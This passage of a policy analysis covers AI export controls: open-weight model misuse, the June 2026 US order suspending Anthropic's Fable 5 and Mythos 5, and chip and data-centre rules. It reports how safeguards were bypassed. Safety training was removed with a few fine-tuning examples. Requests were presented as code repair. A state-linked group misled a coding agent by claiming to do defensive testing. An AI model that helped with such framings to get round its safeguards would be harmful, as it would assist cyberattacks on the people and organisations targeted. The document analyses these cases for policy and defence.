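A licence like Meta's still has some effect on large companies, whose lawyers read the terms, and the developer can sue a firm that breaks them if a court can reach its assets. Llama's terms also required a user whose licence ended to delete the model. But Meta could not make a Chinese military institute do so, and it could not switch off the institute's copy or see how it was used. Outsiders learned about ChatBIT because its makers described it in an academic paper, which a more secretive group would not have published. Breaking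 Meta's terms is also not an export offence in itself, since published software falls outside the EAR.

Copies also spread quickly. Gomes reports that by 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and that many users were altering existing ones. Each alteration puts the model another step away from the person who accepted the original terms.

### What it costs to change a model

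Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little more on new examples. It takes a tiny fraction of the original computing because the model has already learned most of what it needs. Meta trained its early 13-billion-weight Llama models on one to two trillion tokens, or fragments of words. If ChatBIT's 100,000 dialogues averaged 500 tokens each, they had 50 million in total. One pass through them would have taken about 1/40,000 to 1/20,000 of the computing Meta used.

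Meta's own training run took at most 1.6 × 10²³ operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. That is less than 1/600 of the 4E091 threshold. The best-known military use of an American open model therefore involved a model that BIS would not have controlled even if Meta had kept it closed.

Removing safeguards costs even less than adding knowledge. In a 2024 experiment that Gomes describes, Qi and colleagues undid the safety training of an OpenAI model with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that safeguards could be removed with a few dozen examples in a few minutes. European law has a gap here, because a person who changes a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant, which regulators judge mainly by the computing power used to make it.

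Gomes concludes that restricting open weights is misdirected, since the OpenAI model in that experiment was closed, but this goes too far. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can inspect the examples customers upload, retest the tuned model and close the account. It can do none of this when someone has the weights on a private computer.

### Open weights in late 2026

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, and promised to publish them by 27 July. In Moonshot's benchmarks it generally came out ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. On 23 July the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a joint assessment of its hacking ability. Woodward and Rogoyski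 (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, give the results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Full control of a program, out of 41 recent flaws in a browser engine | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that network, in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

Kimi K3 scored 32% overall on the browser test, against 24% for the best earlier open model, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The assessors had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would have got less from those models than the table shows. Users of an open model can remove its safeguards cheaply.

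The assessment came four days before Moonshot's deadline, and neither institute had any power over the release. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models are getting closer to the best closed ones. It also lists an October experiment in which GLM 5.3, another Chinese model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

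Washington's dispute about open weights has thus become largely about Chinese models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that some American officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on these models, in retaliation for the alleged use of American models' answers to copy them. The Treasury Secretary called sanctions an option, according to Lawfare. Lawfare also reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad limits on open models. In the letter, which Microsoft (2026) published, they argue that open models widen access to AI and give Americans more control over the technology they use. Many signatories sell chips, cloud services or applications, so they gain when models are free.

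American export law is a poor tool for this purpose because it governs what leaves the country. It could stop an American cloud company from supplying a Chinese developer, but it cannot take a file off a Chinese website. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once a model's weights are published, controls work only at the right chokepoints. According to Just Security, controls on American open models would require developers to check each user's identity, which would end open access while doing little about misuse within the United States.

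### How existing rules reach a model

Export controls can cover model weights that have no entry of their own on a control list. Under the general rules, as Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI describes them, a model counts as controlled software if it was "specially designed or modified" to develop, produce or use a listed item, such as a missile. It may count as controlled technology if it is "required" for a listed item to reach its controlled performance level. Catch-all controls also cover unlisted models going to a weapons of mass destruction programme, or to a military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo.

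Brockmann suggests that exporters look at how the model was built. A basic learning algorithm has so many applications that it almost never meets these tests. Training data is more informative, because people select and label it according to what they want the model to do. Arms manufacturers often commission their own data sets, so a model trained on one is fairly easy to classify. The method does not work for a general-purpose model that a weapons maker buys off the shelf.

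These international standards would not have covered ChatBIT. The military catch-all does not apply to China because China is not under a UN arms embargo. The American military end-use rule covers China, but only for specified items, and it would not have applied to Llama because Meta had already published the model. Other countries also generally exempt information in the public domain.

Brockmann proposes that governments do four things:

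- state which uses of AI should trigger controls, possibly including fully autonomous weapons
- publish guidance on when a model or data set is "required" or "specially designed"
- add particular technologies, such as facial recognition, to the Wassenaar or EU lists
- extend military end-use controls to more high-risk countries and customers

The guidance would cost little and be useful, since some researchers do not realise that they are exporters. Brockmann also notes that the first proposal is difficult because governments have not agreed which military uses of AI are unacceptable. Officials can cite a treaty when they refuse a licence for nerve-gas equipment, but they have nothing similar for software that selects targets. The proposals would mostly affect custom models and private deals, and none would affect weights that anyone can download.

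### Ciphers or centrifuges?

Opponents of weight controls often argue that AI models resemble encryption more than centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Centrifuges are hard to build and easy to count, so export controls and inspections can slow a nuclear programme. Model weights are a file, and Kimi K3's, stored at four bits each, take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a single ordinary drive. Foreign supply is also a greater problem for controls than it was in the 1990s, when foreign encryption was available but mostly in products that few people used. By 2026 Chinese developers were publishing some of the best open models.

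The comparison with encryption is weaker for models that nobody has published. Zimmermann wrote the first PGP himself, but only a few organisations can afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations, so a government knows whom to regulate. A customer can also use an AI model without receiving a copy. That was not practical for private encryption, because a company that encrypted its customers' messages on its own servers could have read them. A model kept on a server can still disclose controlled information. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* reports that the Law Reform Institute put plain questions to models from four American developers, and each model produced information that probably counts as controlled defence data in at least one category. But the developer can monitor such questions and refuse to answer them.

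Even after a model's weights are published, its size limits who can run it. Loading Kimi K3 takes at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, whereas PGP ran on a home computer. But smaller models run on consumer hardware, and they improve every year.

Encryption can hide a crime, but a model that finds software flaws can help someone commit one. The same model can also help defenders find the flaws first. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) gives this defensive use as the main reason to preserve open models, and says governments should abandon export controls that miss their aims. The defensive benefit is real, but it depends on defenders installing fixes before attackers exploit the flaws, and the Firefox experiment shows how little time they may have.

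Gomes prefers the nuclear comparison but applies it to chips instead of weights. He proposes an international body somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with hardware that can prove what it is running. He argues that restricting weights alone would push users toward unsupervised systems and hurt poorer countries most. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer AI chips. This inequality is well documented, but his evidence that restrictions push users to unsupervised systems is indirect. It concerns smuggled chips and employees who use forbidden chatbots, not people who could not obtain weights.

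The comparison with encryption holds for weights that are already public. A government has a practical chance to intervene before other weights are released, but the 2025 US rule deliberately left the decision to publish to developers.

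## The June 2026 order on two Anthropic models

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can cut off any user at any time, so a government can order it to do so. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, an American AI company, that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models. Anthropic switched both off worldwide in response. According to Nolan (2026), *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model*, this was the first time the US government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in public use.

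### From release to return

Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. They were two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. When they presented their request as ordinary repair work, the model identified software flaws it would otherwise have refused to look for. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, reportedly raised the matter with senior officials on 11 June. The next day officials phoned Anthropic and, according to a person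 close to the company, gave it 90 minutes to withdraw Fable 5. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 that afternoon.

The order was an is-informed letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company without a published rule. It required a licence for any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, 2026), including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report.

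On 26 June Lutnick dropped the requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations named in an annex to a second letter and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that the annex named more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and that the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. He withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

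### Why the shutdown covered everyone

The order applied to people based on their nationality, which Anthropic does not normally know. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An internet address or a payment card suggests where somebody is, but the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, except lawful permanent residents. Anthropic had good reason not to guess, because mistakes could have brought criminal penalties.

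Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes in passing that the shutdown may also have helped Anthropic politically. It made the order's drawbacks visible to American customers, who were legally entitled to keep using the models. Still, nobody has described a check the company could have put in place that evening.

The exemption of 26 June avoided the problem by approving whole organisations. An American power company on the list could give Mythos 5 to all its staff without checking their passports. Officials in the 1990s had also found it easier to approve banks than to judge individual messages. In both cases, a list of approved customers was the first version of the control that a seller could follow.

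### A military-intelligence rule for every foreigner

One of the two legal grounds Lutnick cited was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power. Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked in a letter whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice steps that the section requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

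The other ground was section 744.22(b) of the EAR. It lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users, or be put to military-intelligence use, in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick wrote that officials feared such users could deploy the models. But his order required a licence for every foreign person, whatever they used the models for.

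BIS has usually sent is-informed letters about exports to specific customers, mostly of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Even the 2025 letters on chip-design software covered only China and Chinese military users elsewhere. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities are a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for a worldwide license requirement on that ground.

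Officials could reasonably argue that a ban on users in China and Russia alone would have achieved little. Anthropic already prohibited access from China, and an intelligence officer can open an account through a front company in another country. But almost any useful program could reach a spy that way. If the possibility of diversion justifies licensing every foreign customer, section 744.22 no longer depends on end use, and BIS can use it to control any product without putting it on a list.

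### Is using a model remotely an export?

Customers used Fable 5 through Anthropic's servers and never received a copy. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things the government might have meant to control. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he considers the order's legal framework plausible on its face but doubts that it reaches all remote use.

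| What the government controls | Foreigners affected | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Anthropic staff who handle them | The weights stay on the servers, so ordinary users are unaffected |
| Answers containing controlled information | Users who receive such answers | Lutnick restricted the models themselves, not particular answers |
| Any use of the running model | Every user | BIS had long treated remote use of software as outside its rules |

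The third reading comes closest to what Lutnick ordered, but it has the weakest support. Mayer Brown points to BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which a customer who uses software on a provider's server, without receiving source code or technology, has not received an export. The cloud industry has relied on these opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website when Lutnick sent the letter.

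Congress also seemed to think that BIS lacked this power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. The bill had not become law by June. It is weaker evidence than the opinions, since legislators sometimes pass a bill only to settle a doubt. (When BIS dealt with remote access to chips in November, it attached conditions to exports of the chips themselves.)

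The government's best argument is that remote users can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, in which a rival sends the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that BIS said in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" to technology does not count as releasing it. The essay also compares distillation with reverse engineering. A foreigner in the United States may receive a program's object code, the version a processor runs, even though an expert could laboriously reconstruct source code from it. That comparison helps only users inside the United States, because sending object code abroad can still be an export.

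Even if access counted as an export, the government would have to show that the models are controlled technology. Under the EAR, that means information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify such an item. The essay suggests that Anthropic could also have argued that its models fell under the exemption for published software. That argument seems doubtful, because the public could query the models but not copy them.

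Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that makes litigation software and has employees in Canada, sued over the order in Washington on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reports. It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers. It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. As a result, no court has decided whether remote use of a model is an export. The encryption cases of the 1990s also ended without a final answer after the government loosened its rules.

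BIS had a more conventional option. Mayer Brown suggests that it could have published a control with technical parameters in a holding category on its control list, so that every developer knew which models caused concern, though this would have taken longer.

### Two accounts of the bypass

Officials described the order as a response to Anthropic's conduct. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI "czar", said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated the bypass and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix it or withdraw the model. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, carried a White House official's remarks to Politico that the administration had spent hours pleading with the company before turning to export controls as "a last resort". Another official accused the company of "recklessness" and said it had claimed Amodei was at a wellness retreat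 and could not be reached, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

People close to Anthropic deny nearly all of this. They told Fox Business that there was no retreat, that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. They said the first call was a request to take the model down, with no details. Someone close to the company also told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

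The public record does not establish who behaved badly on the phone, but it contains more evidence about how dangerous the bypass was. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening as the order, that the technique had found a few minor flaws, all previously known.

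When Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, the security specialist who had helped to narrow the Wassenaar text in 2017, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. According to *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026), the bypass as she described it did not unlock Mythos's distinctive ability to find several flaws and chain them into an attack without human help.

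Anthropic had a commercial interest in these findings, but anyone with access to the models could check them. The government's evidence is harder to assess. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says that researchers from that centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, although the order treated the safeguards as inadequate.

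Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass, though their evidence was unclear. Anthropic said the White House never raised this with the company.

Officials had some reason for alarm. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit flaws better than any other model, and that someone will probably find a broad way around its safeguards eventually. A bypass within two days of release could have been the first sign of a broad one. An official told Axios that no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level. That would explain why Commerce left GPT-5.5 alone, but only if the bypass gave access to abilities that only Mythos had, and the published evidence suggests it did not.

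Some observers suspected that the order was retaliation. Anthropic had refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", and the administration had then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Sacks denied any connection. Michael Aaron Cody, who criticizes the order in Foreign Policy In Focus, concludes that the available evidence does not establish retaliatory intent.

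### What defenders lost

In a letter on 14 June, more than 80 security executives and experts asked Commerce to lift the order. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, organised the letter. It had nearly 150 signatories by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They argued that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the bypass only let people review code for weaknesses, which defenders have to do every day. They wanted rules based on scientific evidence and a democratic process.

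Even opponents of the order found fault with the letter. The security specialist Davi Ottenheimer criticised some signatories for playing down abilities they had earlier presented as a threat. Zack Korman, co-founder of an AI security company, said the letter's statements contradicted each other and most defenders had no access to Mythos anyway.

The direct harm to security was probably small. Approved partners lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, and the public lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days. The models had been out for only three days before then, and Anthropic's other models kept working. The order did not backfire in the strict sense, because it did not give attackers a new tool.

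The order kept the software from its target more completely than any earlier control had. Nobody outside Anthropic could use either model from the evening of 12 June until the first exemptions. But people looking for ordinary software flaws could still use GPT-5.5 or download Kimi K2.7, so the order mainly denied them a better product.

The order may have done more harm to trust in American suppliers. A British MP said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5, and French politicians called for AI systems that no foreign government could switch off. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that users in allied countries had no contractual remedy, and argue that access to such models is now a privilege that the producing country can withdraw within days. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios that the order made the government's programme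 for exporting American AI look irrelevant. The following month, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which gave worried foreign customers an alternative that Washington could not shut off.

### How far the comparison with encryption goes

Moussouris proposed a T-shirt with the Amazon researchers' request printed on one side and "this shirt is a munition" on the other. In 1995 the cryptographer Adam Back made a similar shirt, with three lines of encryption code on the front, and encouraged people to break the law by wearing it across the border. Cody extends the comparison to the Zimmermann investigation, the Clipper chip and the 2013 rule on intrusion software, and concludes that governments cannot embargo mathematics that is already public.

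The comparison with intrusion software is a good one. Finding a flaw is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it, just as a testing framework and a spyware console can do the same thing to a phone. BIS proposed in 2015 to require licences for a technical ability, and Lutnick imposed such a requirement in 2026. Neither requirement depended on the user's purpose, and similar foreign products were available in both cases.

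The comparison with PGP is much weaker. Cody describes a trained model as a file that anyone can send in seconds, but the weights of this one stayed with Anthropic, which could stop all use within hours and later restore it customer by customer. Zimmermann could not have withdrawn PGP. Anthropic was closer to a chip-design vendor that can withhold licence keys, and it could also see what its customers were doing.

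Anthropic requires customers to let it keep Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it can look for misuse. An earlier case shows why such records are useful. In September 2025 the company detected a campaign against about 30 organisations, run through its coding agent by a group that it linked with high confidence to the Chinese state. The attackers got the model to do most of the work by telling it that they were doing defensive security testing. This false claim worked much as a false customer name had worked against Cadence's compliance checks. Anthropic was too late to prevent a small number of break-ins, but it could detect the campaign because the software ran on its own servers, whereas the maker of a copied program would not have known about it.

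### A purpose test for each request

Hosting also makes possible a kind of end-use control that earlier sellers of software did not have. Fable 5 runs alongside classifiers, smaller AI systems that examine each exchange and block it if it looks like part of a cyberattack. They do not need to know the user's nationality or rely on a promise. Anthropic sets them to block three kinds of request:

- clearly harmful ones, such as building a chain of exploits
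- ambiguous ones, such as searching for vulnerabilities, which a defender might also want
- some that are probably harmless, as a safety margin

The company gave Fable 5 a wider margin than any earlier model, and says Amazon's technique did not get past it. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of attempts. Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

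Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to close the gap "would only weaken the model for defense", and Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. This burdens legitimate users, as the encryption and intrusion-software rules did, but much less. A programmer whose request is blocked gets an answer from a slightly weaker model within seconds, whereas someone who needed an export licence might wait months.

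Reddie warns that this approach turns companies into gatekeepers. They have to monitor users and judge intent, but they also want to sell as much access as possible. Certificate authorities faced a smaller version of that conflict in the 1990s, when they decided which websites counted as banks.

### Release since July 2026

President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter. It calls for a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release and agree with officials on "trusted partners" for early use. It disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance. The order also gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for deciding which models the framework covers, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

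Companies soon had reason to treat the framework as more than voluntary. DW reported that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. OpenAI called this a short-term step and gave officials the participants' names. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, to report serious bypasses and to provide computing power for official tests. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose a licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick's letter set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

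The trusted-partner list also outlasted the legal requirement behind it. Lutnick announced on 30 June that exports of Mythos 5 no longer needed a licence, but Anthropic restored the model only to the American organisations the government had approved. The company said it was still coordinating with officials on wider access, including for foreign partners.

At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, had not formally reviewed the June letter, and said no such review was required. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that private letters to single companies were replacing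 rules that apply to everyone. BIS had not added anyone to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

The law firm Spencer Fane argued in July that directives backed by criminal penalties made the voluntary framework coercive in practice. The firm had represented Legion against the government, so it was not neutral. It also noted that the terms of Anthropic's commitments were still undisclosed.

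Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun drafting a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is. The proposed scale, which would not bind anyone in government, would score four things: how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score close to zero on the first measure.

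## Training compute: rules on what a data centre is used for

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours because the model ran on computers the company controlled. A foreign developer that wants to train a comparable model needs thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales of those chips to China. At first the rules depended mostly on a chip's speed and destination. From 2025 officials also tried to control what data centres did with the chips, including data centres in third countries that rent out computing power over the Internet.

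### Why chips are easier to control than code

Chips can't be copied the way software can, so a seller who ships 10,000 of them knows the buyer received no more than 10,000. Few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train large AI models, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. The US government claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology. A large cluster needs a building, cooling and megawatts of electricity, and its owner has to buy new chips every few years to keep up with competitors.

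It is much harder to tell what the chips are for. To train a model, a computer multiplies large tables of numbers, compares the model's outputs with the right answers and adjusts the weights, billions of times. The arithmetic is the same for a translation model as for a model that picks out targets from radar signals. The models differ in their training data, which customers keep private, and in how somebody later uses them, perhaps in another country. ChatBIT's makers started from a model that Meta had trained for general use, so even a full record of Meta's training run would not have revealed a military purpose.

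For years the export rules also did not cover rented computing power. BIS opinions had left it outside the rules, along with remote use of software, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not import a restricted chip could therefore rent one in Malaysia. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, experts describe remote access as a "path of least resistance" for companies that the chip controls were meant to stop.

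### The May 2025 statement on training

BIS first tried to narrow the gap by purpose. On 13 May 2025, the day it told its staff not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it also published a policy statement about training. BIS (2025) wrote that access to advanced chips for training could enable military intelligence work and weapons of mass destruction in China, Macau and the other countries under an American arms embargo. It did not write a new rule. It explained when the existing catch-all controls might already require a licence, and named three situations:

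- a company sells or transfers chips to a data-centre operator that will use them to train models for a client with headquarters in one of those countries
- an operator that already holds the chips turns them over to such training
- an American person or company supports the training, for example under a service contract

In each case, the company had to know that the model would serve a weapons programme or a military-intelligence user. A chip seller would therefore need to know that the operator planned to train a model, that a Chinese client had ordered it and that the client would use it for a forbidden purpose. When the chips were sold, the model would not yet exist, and the client might not have decided how to use it.

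The wording was also ambiguous. The introduction limited the licence requirement to models for weapons or military intelligence, but the list below it mentioned only training for companies from the embargoed countries. Sellers could read the requirement as covering all training for Chinese clients if they went by the list, or almost none if they went by the introduction. BIS also warned that it could put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that "could support" the forbidden uses, even if nobody had broken the rules.

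BIS issued guidance for sellers on the same day, with 11 new red flags and seven recommended checks. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS lays groundwork for more high probability based enforcement* (2025) quotes several of them. A seller should worry if it cannot find out where the customer's parent company is headquartered, if a data centre cannot confirm it has enough power and cooling for the chips, or if a rental company cannot affirm that its users are not Chinese. These checks help expose a false customer or a data centre that does not exist, but they would not reveal what a model is for, so BIS could only ask sellers to treat the customer's nationality as a warning about use.

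The statement covered training a model but not inference, which means running a finished model. It would not have covered an army that used a model every day to sort intercepted messages.

### H200 chips for China on certified conditions

BIS's default had been to refuse licences to send advanced AI chips to China. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed this to case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory speed within a set limit. TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200, which does arithmetic at the same speed as the older H100 but has faster memory, qualified.

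Some of the conditions protected American buyers. Sales to China could not delay American orders, and the total computing power of a chip model sent to China could not exceed half of what the seller had shipped to customers in the United States. The other conditions dealt with purpose. An applicant had to:

- confirm that the chips were not for military, military-intelligence or weapons use, and that no such user would have remote access to them
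- obtain a description of the buyer's own customer checks and pass it to BIS
- list any intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, or with parent companies there
- verify, if the buyer rented out computing power, that it would not pass on model weights trained on the chips to anyone the licence did not name, unless BIS agreed

An independent laboratory in the United States also had to test each shipment, or a sample of it, to check that the chips were no faster than the application stated. The test did not cover their use. BIS promised to confirm the certifications routinely, using "any methods it deems appropriate", but it named no method that would show what a buyer in Shenzhen was training.

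BIS had stopped enforcing its only general control on model weights eight months earlier, but the condition on weights put a small version of it into the terms of a chip sale. Read literally, the condition would prevent a Chinese cloud company from publishing a model trained on rented H200s, since anyone can download published weights. Chinese companies that release open models would have to keep much of this work private to honour the promise. If they published it anyway, the Chinese army could download the results.

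BIS estimated that the policy would add 100 applications a year and a total of 28.3 hours of paperwork, or about 17 minutes per application. That may be enough time to fill in the form, but not to investigate a cloud company's customers.

In July, Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that more Chinese buyers had licences but had received almost no chips. The first chips arrived in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company was allowed up to about 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By then Beijing was restricting imports to make Chinese companies less dependent on American technology.

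AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that by November Washington had approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Several internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, and some 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's approval. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them but did not explain why. Morrison Foerster does not list the January policy among BIS's November changes, so the policy appears to remain in force but unused.

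Beijing kept more chips out of China than Washington did. The Institute for Security and Technology's experts object that the American policy gave China high-end chips it would not otherwise have had. The chips' computing power supports this objection, since a company with 10,000 H200s running at a third of their full speed could complete 10²⁶ operations, the old threshold for controlling a model's weights, in just under a year. The best argument for the sales is that they keep Chinese developers reliant on an American supplier, and Beijing's restrictions suggest that it shares this view.

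### Section 744.24 and the customer's headquarters

BIS released a third design on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later as section 744.24 of the EAR. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies getting round the chip controls by renting computing power in third countries.

According to Morrison Foerster, a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to certain customers. These are companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered there. "Significant" means a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12,000,000.

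BIS no longer needs to ask what a model is for. Lawyers call section 744.24 an end-use control because it depends on what the data centre will do with the chips. But the use in question is serving a particular kind of customer, so the rule works mostly as an end-user control with a size limit. The seller has to find out who will rent the computing power, which is easier than finding out whether a future model will help a missile designer.

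The table applies the test to a data centre in Japan that buys Nvidia H100 chips, assuming that the seller knows the plan, no other restriction applies and the data centre serves no other Chinese customers.

| What the data centre will do | Licence needed under section 744.24? |
|---|---|
| Rent 5,000 chips to Japanese carmakers | No |
| Rent 500 chips to a Chinese AI company | No, because this is below the threshold |
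| Rent 1,000 chips to the American subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes |
| Rent a Chinese company 500 chips there and 500 at a linked site | Yes, because the two sites count together |
| Rent 1,000 chips to a Chinese online shop for product recommendations | No, if the exception for recommender systems applies |
| Let the shop use the same chips to train a chatbot | Yes, because the use has changed |

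Sites count as linked if the operator networks them to share resources and balance work as one system. Without this rule, an operator could have divided a large cluster among several small buildings. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with many sites consider separating the computing power they rent to Chinese customers from the rest.

The last row matters because a licence requirement that applied only on the day of sale would be easy to avoid. An operator could buy chips for Japanese customers and find a Chinese tenant a month later. Under section 744.24, that change is a transfer that needs a licence, even if the operator had nothing to do with the original export. The control also covers American chips inside foreign-made equipment, however small their share of its value.

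Operators that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that keep serving them without one will "face future export restrictions". The threat concerns future chip orders, because BIS cannot remove chips already installed in a data centre in Asia. BIS's power resembles that of a chip-design vendor that can refuse the next licence key, except that the chips an operator already owns keep running.

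### What 12,000,000 TPP can train

An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or slightly more than four of Nvidia's 72-chip racks of newer Blackwell chips.

Running perfectly, 760 H100s would do about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. At a more realistic third of full speed, or 2.5 × 10¹⁷, a data centre at the threshold would need this long for three jobs:

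| Job | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A model at the old threshold for controlled weights | 10²⁶ | 12.7 years |
| Meta's early 13-billion-weight Llama model | at most 1.6 × 10²³ | about a week |
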